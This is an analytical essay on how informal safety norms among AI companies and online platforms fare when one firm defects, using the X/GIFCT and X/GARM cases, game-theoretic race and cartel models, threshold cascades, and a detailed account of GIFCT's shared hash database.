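# What happens to informal safety norms among AI providers when one firm defects

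## Informal safety norms and what counts as breaking one

An informal safety norm is a safety practice that several firms follow and expect of one another, though no law requires it. AI companies and online platforms follow many such norms. Some firms share fingerprints of banned images and videos. Most large chatbot providers refuse certain requests that they could lawfully answer, and the companies with the most capable models publish the conditions under which they would hold a model back. Any firm can legally drop such a practice, and its rivals then have to decide whether to continue it.

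The social network X, formerly Twitter, broke with two such arrangements, of which one continued and the other halted. In 2017 it helped to found the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members pool hashes of terrorist material. Hashes are short digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a copy of an image, video or text without anyone sharing the file itself. X left in 2025, but a record seven companies joined that year and the forum ended it with 39 members, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded the second, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), in 2019 to help advertisers avoid funding hate speech and misinformation. X sued GARM, the WFA and several advertisers on 6 August 2024. Webster (2024), in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*, reported that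 the WFA halted the alliance two days later because it could not afford the legal fight.

The forum grew and the alliance closed partly because of what X did to each. By leaving GIFCT, X gave up its own access to the shared database, and the other members went on with one contributor fewer. With GARM, X went to court to challenge the advertisers' freedom to act together, a month after it had rejoined the alliance at the start of July 2024, according to Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers. GARM had two full-time staff and could not afford to defend that freedom. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), but GARM had closed nineteen months earlier, so the merits of the case had little effect on the outcome. Under the settlement that WFA (2026) announced that July, the federation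 will not restart GARM or anything similar. The two cases also differ in subject, in the money at stake and in what members got for belonging, so they cannot show on their own which difference mattered.

### What turns a habit into a norm

On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Many firms do the same thing without any such norm among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to.

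Company practices divide in the same way. A lab would back up its servers even if it had no rivals. But a lab that holds a finished model for six more weeks of testing may lose customers, and how long it will accept those losses depends a good deal on whether its rivals test too. If a rival stops both practices, the lab is likely to abandon only the testing. Bicchieri's account is about people, though, and a company can change in ways that a person rarely does. For example, a new owner may share none of the old expectations, as when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022.

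Informal safety norms go beyond the legal floor, which is the minimum the law requires of every firm, whatever the others do. A practice can begin as an informal norm and become part of the floor when a legislature makes it law, and it may be voluntary in one country but compulsory in another.

### Four forms

Norms among AI companies take four forms, which differ mainly in who wrote the rule down and who can change it.

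Some norms have a membership body with rules. The clearest AI example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can build the most capable general AI models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge that they pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose how it evaluates and reduces those risks. It must also show that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of funding. These entry conditions don't specify what happens to a member that later weakens its reviews. Membership also has benefits. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement under which signatories share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including any relevant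 to biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, according to its *Progress Update*.

A company can make a public pledge without being admitted to any group. It announces what it will do, usually alongside other companies and often at a government's invitation. Several AI companies did this at the White House in July 2023, and a wider group did so at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Companies make these pledges to the public and the government that asked for them, so a company that breaks one may have more to fear from officials and journalists than from its competitors.

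Some informal norms start as a policy that one company publishes for itself and rivals then copy. Safety frameworks, the published policies in which frontier labs set out which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require, began this way. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within a year OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Copying made this a norm, because other labs have no reason to feel bound by a policy that only one lab has.

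Last, a norm may be an unwritten convention. In the early years of commercial chatbots, the large providers all refused to write pornography. Each had its own usage rules, but no joint document committed them to a common line, and they kept to it because of their own sense of what a respectable chatbot did. Conventions matter a lot in a young industry. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points out that where no mature standard exists to measure against, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. The baseline therefore drops if the industry's habits get worse.

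A single practice can take more than one of these forms. The Frontier Model Forum asks its members to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks, so a lab that withdrew its safety framework altogether might be abandoning both its own policy and a condition of its membership.

### Ways of breaking one

A firm defects when it openly or quietly stops following a practice that the others still follow or had agreed to follow. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a firm may have good reasons to stop. Whether it stops openly matters a great deal because rivals can respond only to what they can see.

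X left GIFCT openly, so everyone could learn of it and the forum could respond. The forum published X's reason for leaving (to focus on its internal trust and safety work), thanked X for its contributions and kept recruiting.

When a firm lapses quietly, rivals have nothing to respond to. Barkett and colleagues add that such a lapse may not even involve a decision. They start from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. For years engineers had documented erosion in the O-ring seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, and each flight that came home safely made the erosion look more acceptable, until the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier labs are vulnerable to the same drift. Commercial pressure is intense, every release without a disaster makes stricter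 standards harder to argue for, safety findings may never reach the people who decide on a release, and the labs largely check themselves. Their historical cases, chosen for the quality of the records, are all disasters, so they show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Still, if Barkett and colleagues are right, a firm can defect while everyone there sincerely believes that the rule is in force.

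Outsiders have trouble spotting a lapse even when they look for one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed about its 2023 pledges. Eleven scored zero on the pledge to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model. A zero might mean that the company did nothing, or that it did a lot but published none of it. Observability is how easily rivals and outsiders can see whether a firm still follows a practice. Where it is poor, a lapse may go unpunished for years, but it also gives rivals no cue to follow.

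A firm can avoid breaking a safety promise by rewriting it. This is easy with safety frameworks because the labs design them, define the risks and choose the tests, and each lab can revise its own without asking anyone, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, notes. The paper rates government pledges and the labs' frameworks, taken together, as failing on four of its six dimensions and strained on the other two. After a rewrite, critics have to compare versions and argue over wording, and a rival that wants to relax its own policy has a text to copy. Some labs have gone further and included a competitor clause, which lets them change their requirements in response to what rivals do. Many revisions are ordinary maintenance, as tests go out of date and models change, but a rewrite amounts to defection when it drops something that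 the other firms still do.

A firm that never adopted a practice has not, strictly speaking, defected, but its effect on the others can be much the same because they bear a burden that it avoids. They cannot accuse it of breaking a promise, so they can only recruit it, ignore it or refuse to deal with it, and competition law may forbid a joint refusal. Absence from a group is also weaker evidence than it seems that a firm rejects the practice. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported that more than 30 companies joined an Nvidia-led security group in July 2026, but three leading labs did not. All three were already members of the Frontier Model Forum, which has its own arrangement for sharing information about threats.

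### Disagreement

Defection depends on what a firm does, regardless of its opinion of the practice. A company that praises a practice but drops it has defected, while one that thinks the practice useless and argues publicly for scrapping it has not, as long as it keeps following it in the meantime.

A dispute in September 2026 involved disagreement but no defection. OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI, modeled on the industry authority that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027 at the latest, without government oversight. In a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs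 of forming a "cartel". But he also wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the argument is over who writes them. Cohere had broken no rule, since the body did not yet exist.

*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a study of six norms between states that include the ban on torture and the moratorium on commercial whaling, suggests that a norm tends to weaken when challengers deny its core claim. It tends to stay robust when they dispute only how it applies, as long as that dispute does not become permanent. Gomez's complaint looks like a dispute over application. But in the study's modern cases, such disputes became fundamental because of a perception that the institutions in charge were procedurally unfair, which is what Gomez alleges. X's objection to GARM was fundamental from the day of the suit. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, wrote that no small group should be able to monopolise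 "what gets monetized", an objection that applies to any version of the alliance.

Six cases about governments are weak evidence for a rule about companies, which have an extra reason to present a cost saving as a principle. Two facts help to distinguish honest disagreement from an excuse. The first is when the firm objected, since an objection raised before it stopped following the norm is more believable than one raised afterwards. The second is whether the firm does something else toward the same goal that outsiders can inspect. The reason given for X's exit from GIFCT, a focus on internal safety work, is a claim of the second kind, and it is only as credible as the evidence X publishes about that work.

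### What can happen afterwards

After one firm defects, the norm may hold: the remaining firms keep the practice and still expect it of one another, whatever the defector does. It may weaken, so that fewer firms follow it or the practice covers less. A law may replace it, and the defector then has to comply too. Or it may end, when the remaining firms also drop the practice and nobody expects it of them anymore.

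Scholars of international relations disagree about how often norms end. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, drew on six case studies and concluded that a norm's wording matters once its challengers are stronger than its defenders. A precise norm in changing surroundings dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examined norms that other scholars had pronounced dead, including those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and found that states had modified or replaced them, or that the norms had become obsolete. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Percy and Sandholtz call a norm dead only if it no longer exists in any form, which rarely happens. For companies, a less strict definition makes more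 sense, in which a norm has ended once firms no longer expect the practice of one another, even if traces of it survive in a policy document.

Percy and Sandholtz also warn against judging a norm's health by compliance alone, since norms can survive many violations. If two of six AI labs skip a safety report, the norm may be failing, or it may be sound and the two labs may face bad press for breaking it. How the other four react is better evidence than the number of violations. Percy and Sandholtz's optimism about the resilience of norms applies less well to AI. They attribute this resilience to larger surrounding structures, such as treaties and neighbouring rules built up over generations. AI safety frameworks date from 2023 and have far less of this support.

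An organisation can also close while the practice it promoted continues. The joint effort ended in August 2024, and under the terms of the settlement GARM will not return. Each advertiser can still decide where to spend its own money, and when the federation announced the settlement, it said it agreed with X that brand-safety innovation benefits everyone. It is harder to tell from outside whether advertisers also stopped expecting caution of one another.

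## Why one firm's departure can end a norm, and when it does not

Whether a norm survives one firm's departure depends on what the remaining firms gain by keeping the practice, and on how much of that gain they lose when a rival stops. Economists' simplest model of this choice is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. For two AI labs, cooperating could mean testing every new model for six weeks before release, and defecting could mean releasing it immediately.

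The game has four payoffs. When both labs test, each gets the reward, R, and when neither does, each gets the punishment, P. When only one tests, it gets the sucker's payoff, S, and its rival gets the temptation, T. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, a lab gains by skipping the tests whether its rival tests (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). Both labs therefore skip them, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both tested.

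### Repetition and the chance of getting caught

Labs compete repeatedly, so a lab that cheats today may suffer for it later. The strength of this deterrent depends on the lab's discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit a period from now. A firm that can borrow and lend freely at 10 per cent per period has a δ of 1/1.10, or about 0.91. A firm that may not survive until the next period has a lower δ.

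Suppose that each lab tests for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other has stopped. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A lab that keeps testing earns R in every period, while a lab that stops earns T once and P ever after. As an average per period, with later periods counting for less, the cheat earns (1 − δ)T + δP. Testing pays if R is at least that much, which rearranges to

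δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the textbook's numbers, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so a lab keeps testing if it values profit next period at least half as much as the same profit now.

This calculation gives the rival one period to notice. If a breach goes unnoticed for L periods, the cheat collects T for all of them, and the condition becomes

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where δᴸ is δ to the power L. With L = 1 the lab still needs a δ of 0.5. With L = 4 it needs the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84, and with L = 12 about 0.94. A lab with a δ of 0.7 would keep a norm that rivals can check every period and break one that they can check only every fourth, even though it stands to gain and lose the same amounts per period in both cases.

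Price-fixing cartels face the same problem, and economists have studied them for much longer. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows how the threshold changes with the number of firms. If n firms share a market equally at a high price, a firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole market for one period, and deterring it requires a discount factor δ of at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Cartels also last longer when firms can see one another's prices, deal with each other often and face few new competitors. Fast innovation and unequal costs make cartels harder to sustain.

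By most of these criteria, frontier labs seem unlikely to sustain cooperation, since they innovate quickly and do much of their work out of sight. But the formula for n firms probably overstates how much the number of firms affects a safety norm, because a lab that skips six weeks of testing gains some customers but not the whole market.

Ivaldi and colleagues add two conditions for any threat to work: the cheat must lose more from the punishment than it gained by cheating, and the other firms must find it in their interest to carry out the punishment. The second condition may be hard to meet for safety norms. If the other labs can punish a lab for dropping its tests only by dropping their own, they harm the public and may harm themselves too. Some cartels have had more targeted punishments. In one European case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head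 to head with a single rival. A group of AI companies has the milder option of reserving something useful for its members.

### Five firms and a member-only benefit

In a simple model, five identical firms all follow a safety practice. Each firm that complies gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1, for instance by raising public trust in the industry's products. Complying costs a firm 3, plus 0.75 for each firm that has left, because firms that leave can undercut those that remain. Firms that comply also receive a member-only benefit, e, such as access to a shared database.

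Let m be the number of firms that have already gone. A firm that stays receives e and the 1 that its own compliance brings it, and pays 3 + 0.75m. The benefit from other compliers reaches it whether it stays or goes, so that part drops out of the comparison. It stays if 1 + e is at least 3 + 0.75m, or

e ≥ 2 + 0.75m

| Firms already gone (m) | Cost of complying | Smallest e at which the next firm stays |
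|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

With e = 2.5, no firm wants to leave first, because each earns 5 − 3 + 2.5 = 4.5 and would earn only 4 by leaving alone. Then a new owner buys one of the five firms and withdraws it for unrelated reasons. The other four value the practice as much as before, but they would now need an e of 2.75 to stay, so a second firm leaves. That raises the requirement to 3.5, and the rest follow until nobody complies and everyone earns 0. This is a cascade: each firm that drops the practice makes the next one more likely to drop it.

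With e = 3, the same departure does not spread, because the remaining four firms need an e of only 2.75 to keep complying. Each now gets 3.25 instead of 5, but would get only 3 by leaving. But a second outside departure would raise the requirement to 3.5 and set off the cascade. Rebuilding the norm is harder than keeping it. After a full collapse with e = 3, a firm would return only if at least three of the other four already complied, so no firm would go first.

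Adding e turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this game with two hunters, who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each gets 4 if they hunt the stag together, 3 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to join in.

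The five firms are in the same position whenever e is between 2 and 5, so what they expect of each other matters as much as what they earn. A firm that thinks each of the other four is equally likely to leave or stay expects two departures, and will stay only if e is at least 3.5. So if e is 3, a convincing rumour that others will leave could end the norm before any firm has left.

Bicchieri's two conditions for following a norm can fail separately. One firm's departure immediately weakens the expectation that others will comply. But firms may still believe that others think they ought to comply if the remaining firms make clear that they still disapprove of leaving. A firm that cares about this disapproval has, in effect, a larger e. The five-firm calculation leaves out this effect.

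### Firms with different breaking points

Real firms are not identical, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how much differences within a group can matter. It defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in.

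Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group did. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from a group's average level of interest to how interest varies within it.

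Five firms with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 all abandon a practice once the first one does. With thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, only the first leaves. Differences in the member-only benefit, e, can produce exactly these thresholds. If the five firms get an e of 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4 and 4.5, they leave one after another, but raising the second firm's e to 3 stops the process after the first departure. The four followers in the group that collapses have an average e of 3.5, although an e of 3 was enough to hold the remaining four together when the firms were identical. The firm most likely to leave next therefore matters most for protecting a norm, and a benefit aimed at that firm may do more than a larger one spread across the group.

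### Models made for AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − h, where h is the hostility between teams.

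When no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, a team that trims its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the amount trimmed divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × h. But the trimming also adds the same amount of disaster risk to the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

s = μ/(hn)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and h = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80 per cent. Halving the hostility brings the five teams down to 60 per cent and lets the two teams take full precautions. A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agrees on numbers. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.

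Armstrong and colleagues also found that if two teams know both their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. This is not a strong argument against observability, because the teams in the model choose only once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. They also learn how strong a rival is, not whether it has kept a promise.

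Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more favourable view of transparency by letting firms respond. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the stronger firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, λ, a kind of average rate of disaster. Three outcomes are possible:

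- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot settle into pacing, which means advancing together no faster than safety research.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between these values, the firms again face something like a stag hunt, where one firm's slowdown helps only if the other slows down too.

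Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's progress from its rival for a time L. A firm can now race unseen and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. When the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing survives only if L stays below a limit, which is the δᴸ condition derived in a different way. The limit depends heavily on the danger. With the same g, α and β, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, their formula allows a lag about seven times as long at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a lab, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

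*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises, which neither of these models includes. In its model, firms race for a large prize. A firm that takes precautions pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while one that skips them avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed v. A winner that skipped precautions loses everything with probability p. Firms tend to copy whichever firms are doing best.

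If p is below 1 − 1/v, the whole group does better when firms skip precautions. If p is above 1 − 1/(3v), firms learn to take precautions on their own. For v = 1.5 those limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the group would do better if firms took precautions, but firms come to skip them. When Han and colleagues let firms pledge safety to one another and penalise pledge-breakers, firms in this middle range skipped precautions less often. For much of the range, the most successful firms pledged, took precautions only with partners who had also pledged, and slowed down any partner that cheated. But where punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some firms signed the pledge and ignored it. The model also assumes that firms can see clearly whether a partner has cheated, which outsiders rarely can with AI labs.

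Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, concentrated on trust. In their account a company cooperates more readily if it

- is confident that others will do the same,
- gains a lot when everyone cooperates,
- loses little if it cooperates alone,
- gains little by exploiting others,
- and loses a lot when everyone defects.

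A company that visibly trusts a rival less gives the rival reason to trust it less, and visibly trusting it more has the opposite effect. In the hunters' game, a fall in confidence from 80 to 70 per cent is enough to end cooperation, even if every payoff stays the same. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness because it stops one misread action from starting a spiral of distrust.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest alone could lead them to choose the moratorium. The advantage a racing country gains is (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level it keeps and σ is how unpredictable the race is, so cutting safety gives a country very little advantage when the outcome depends mostly on luck.

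### Where the models may be wrong

The five-firm model's pessimistic result depends largely on the assumption, represented by the 0.75, that each departure makes staying more expensive. But customers may prefer safer providers, in which case a departure could help the firms that stay. If every departure lowered the cost of complying by 0.25, a firm would stay whenever e was at least 2 − 0.25m. This threshold would fall as firms left, so a cascade could not start.

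Askell and colleagues note that customers who can judge safety will pay more for it, and that unsafe products damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. They use these incentives to explain why drug companies, which also race to market, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They doubt these incentives are as strong for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise allows that the market or the fear of regulation may give companies reason to be safe, but warns that fierce competition can distort how they weigh these incentives. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may be worth less than people assume, since latecomers can copy, which would give companies less reason to hurry.

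Differences between firms could make a norm easier or harder to sustain. In the cartel theory of Ivaldi and colleagues, the smaller of two firms has more to gain by cheating. A firm with a fifth of the market will cooperate only if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives to future profits, is at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a firm with half the market. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that when firms in a simulated race vary widely in how many others they are connected to and can influence, private and collective interests conflict less and there is less need for regulation.

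People also differ in how they play such games. The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each. Players who skip safety earn more in every round but risk losing everything at the end. Language models used more extreme strategies than people, whose choices varied more. Players in an experiment are not company boards, but the result is a reason to be wary of any model in which all firms behave alike.

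Nobody has measured the payoffs either. The values of 3, 0.75 and e are invented, and no AI company has published how much business it loses from a month of testing. Theory cannot make up for the missing data. Under the folk theorem, as *Repeated Games* roughly states it, repetition can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone, if the players are patient enough. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that economics offers little guidance on which of these outcomes an industry will settle on. Askell and colleagues add that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may defect without meaning to, and often disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. The models are therefore better at showing whether a change strengthens or weakens a norm than at forecasting whether a given norm will last.

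### Predictions that the cases can test

Norms should fail differently depending on whether breaches are visible. If rivals can see a breach within weeks, firms have more reason to keep the practice, but a breach can quickly lead others to abandon it because everyone learns of it at the same time. If nobody can see breaches, several firms may abandon the practice separately, and this may go unnoticed for years. It would count against this prediction if firms kept a practice for a long time even though no outsider could check it and no law required it.

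A departure should do less damage where the group withholds something valuable from leavers, as GIFCT does with its shared database, than where firms have only made a promise, as with pledges to governments. It would be evidence against the five-firm model if one exit led all the other members to leave a group with a useful database, or if a pledge with no such benefit and no public pressure behind it lasted through several defections.

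The number of firms is the factor whose effect is hardest to predict. Cartel theory and most of the race models imply that larger groups are more fragile, partly because more firms could leave. If each firm has a 5 per cent chance every year of withdrawing for outside reasons, the chance of at least one departure in a year is 23 per cent with five firms and 64 per cent with twenty. But one exit among twenty probably harms the others less than one among five, and a shared database gains value with each contributor. Large groups with a good member-only benefit should therefore lose members fairly often but seldom collapse. Departures from small groups should be rarer and more dangerous. Frontier labs are a small group, as the Frontier Model Forum had only six members in mid-2025.

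## Shared databases: what a firm loses when it leaves

In the five-firm model, a norm can survive one firm's departure if the remaining firms still benefit enough from belonging. GIFCT, which has a members-only database, is a real case to compare with the model. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and it has been an independent organisation since 2020.

### From upload to match

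Suppose moderators at a member platform find a terrorist group's propaganda video. The platform computes a hash of the video, which nobody can use to rebuild the original. If the video meets GIFCT's written criteria, the hash goes into the shared database with labels describing what the video shows. The platform does not share the video itself or any information about the person who posted it.

Later, somebody uploads the same video to another member's service. That platform hashes the upload, compares it automatically with the database and finds a match. It flags the video for human review, and if the reviewer confirms the match, the platform applies its own rules. One platform may delete the video, while another leaves it up because it appears in a news report. According to GIFCT's 2025 annual report, adding a hash never triggers automatic action on another member's service.

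An ordinary hash changes completely if an uploader crops a picture or adds a caption, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture is slightly altered. PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, turns an image into 256 bits. Facebook recommends treating two images as copies if at most 31 bits differ. Unrelated images typically differ in about 128. A looser threshold would catch more altered copies but also flag more innocent pictures, which is one reason for a person to check each match.

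At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts). That is nearly six hashes per item, probably because people keep editing and reposting the same footage and platforms use more than one hashing method.

Letting each member decide what to do with a match helps very different companies take part. GIFCT acknowledges that members may define terrorism slightly differently. At first the database covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT added footage filmed by attackers in 2019, and manifestos and branded propaganda after 2021. Most hashes now carry a label for the kind of behaviour involved. Of the labelled hashes, 76 per cent concern the glorification of terrorist acts and only 2 per cent an imminent, credible threat. Glorification is a matter of judgement, so two members could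 reasonably disagree about the same match.

Members also get help during attacks. When an attacker live-streams a killing, copies spread within minutes, and GIFCT's board can activate a procedure that lets members hash the footage under a label for that event. It did so after a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December 2025, and by the end of the year the database held 6,652 hashes with that label. GIFCT activated its incident procedures 14 times in 2025, but only two activations involved hashing an attacker's footage. The rest mostly involved sharing information about an attack and its perpetrator.

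Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. A platform that leaves can still hash its own material and look for copies of it, but it no longer learns what the other members have found. The loss is probably greatest just after an attack, before the platform has had time to find the footage itself.

### X stops paying and then leaves

Wired reported in September 2024 that Twitter had stopped paying GIFCT after Musk took over in October 2022. Twitter kept its seat on the operating board, although the board's members are supposed to provide GIFCT's budget. The other members could have expelled it but chose not to.

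GIFCT members had reasons besides money to want X out. In August 2024 The Sunday Times reported that members thought X's place on the board undermined GIFCT's credibility, according to BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility*. The newspaper also reported concern within GIFCT about Hamas posts on X.

Expelling X would also have hurt the other members. They would have lost whatever X contributed to the database, and a very large platform would have stopped checking uploads against it. They would also have antagonized a company that sued GARM and several advertisers that same month. In cartel theory, firms must find it in their own interest to punish a cheat, and it isn't clear that GIFCT's board members would have. The threat of losing a benefit does little to deter a firm that has good reason to think nobody will carry it out. Meanwhile,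 X had stopped meeting one of its obligations and still had all the benefits of membership.

GIFCT then changed its bylaws to require minimum contributions from 2025, which spared the board from singling out one company. GIFCT said the dues would make its finances more sustainable and equitable. X gave up its board seat in September 2024 and ended its membership in 2025. The timing suggests that X may not have wanted to pay, but X said it wanted to focus on its internal work, and no public evidence settles the matter.

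A compulsory fee is a crude test of commitment. It removes members that contribute nothing, but a company can pay its dues, ignore every match and remain in good standing. Fees may also deter small platforms, which often have the fewest moderators and the most to gain from other companies' hashes.

### What happened to the others

No general exit followed. According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), seven companies joined that year: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. This brought the total to 39 members. Members also elected Discord and Twitch to the 2026 operating board, where they joined the three remaining founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. The database grew by about 123,500 hashes, or roughly 5 per cent.

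GIFCT's finances held up as well. In 2025 it took in $3,760,921 from members and outside contributors and spent $3,239,223, a surplus of about $522,000. X had already stopped paying, so its formal exit cost GIFCT little or no money. But the accounts give a single figure for all contributions, so they don't show how much the new dues raised or whether the three founders paid most of the costs.

According to the accounts, GIFCT spent $215,588 on the database and incident response together, less than 7 per cent of its total spending, and $391,669 on its academic research network. Members' own staff do most of the work of finding, reviewing and hashing material, and GIFCT's budget doesn't include that work. A group can therefore offer its members a useful service for little money, but only while enough of them keep contributing.

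The five-firm model predicts this outcome for a group with a good member-only benefit, but there are several other explanations. The newcomers may not have joined for the database. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that use it or are connecting to it, and none of the seven newcomers is among them, though some may connect later and the list may be incomplete. AI companies and music services can join for other reasons, such as research, incident bulletins, contact with other companies' investigators, and credibility with governments. GIFCT itself credits a new programme that helps applicants meet its entry conditions.

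GIFCT members must publicly ban terrorist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. While working with GIFCT in 2025, three platforms published their first transparency report and six made a public human-rights commitment. The benefits of membership therefore gave GIFCT influence over companies before they joined.

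Staying in GIFCT also costs a company little business. Few users or advertisers want terrorist propaganda, so X was unlikely to win many customers from the other members by leaving. In the five-firm model, each departure makes compliance more expensive for the firms that stay, but X's departure probably added almost nothing to their costs. Much of the work would also continue without GIFCT, since EU law has required platforms since June 2022 to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. Delaying a model for testing is likely to cost a lab far more than staying in GIFCT costs a platform.

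### What outsiders cannot check

Membership numbers show that companies find GIFCT worth joining, but they are a poor measure of how much terrorist material members remove. The transparency reports that GIFCT requires need only include the number of takedowns in general, so a member can comply without disclosing how many matches it received from the database or how many it acted on. X's exit was easy to see, but even other members would have almost no way to tell if a company stayed and stopped reviewing its matches.

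The contents of the database are difficult to check too. An auditor cannot turn a hash back into a picture and would need the original material, which members delete when their retention periods end. Members can comment on one another's entries, but only about 2 per cent of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025. The vast majority of that feedback agreed with the labels, which is mildly reassuring, though those hashes were not a random sample.

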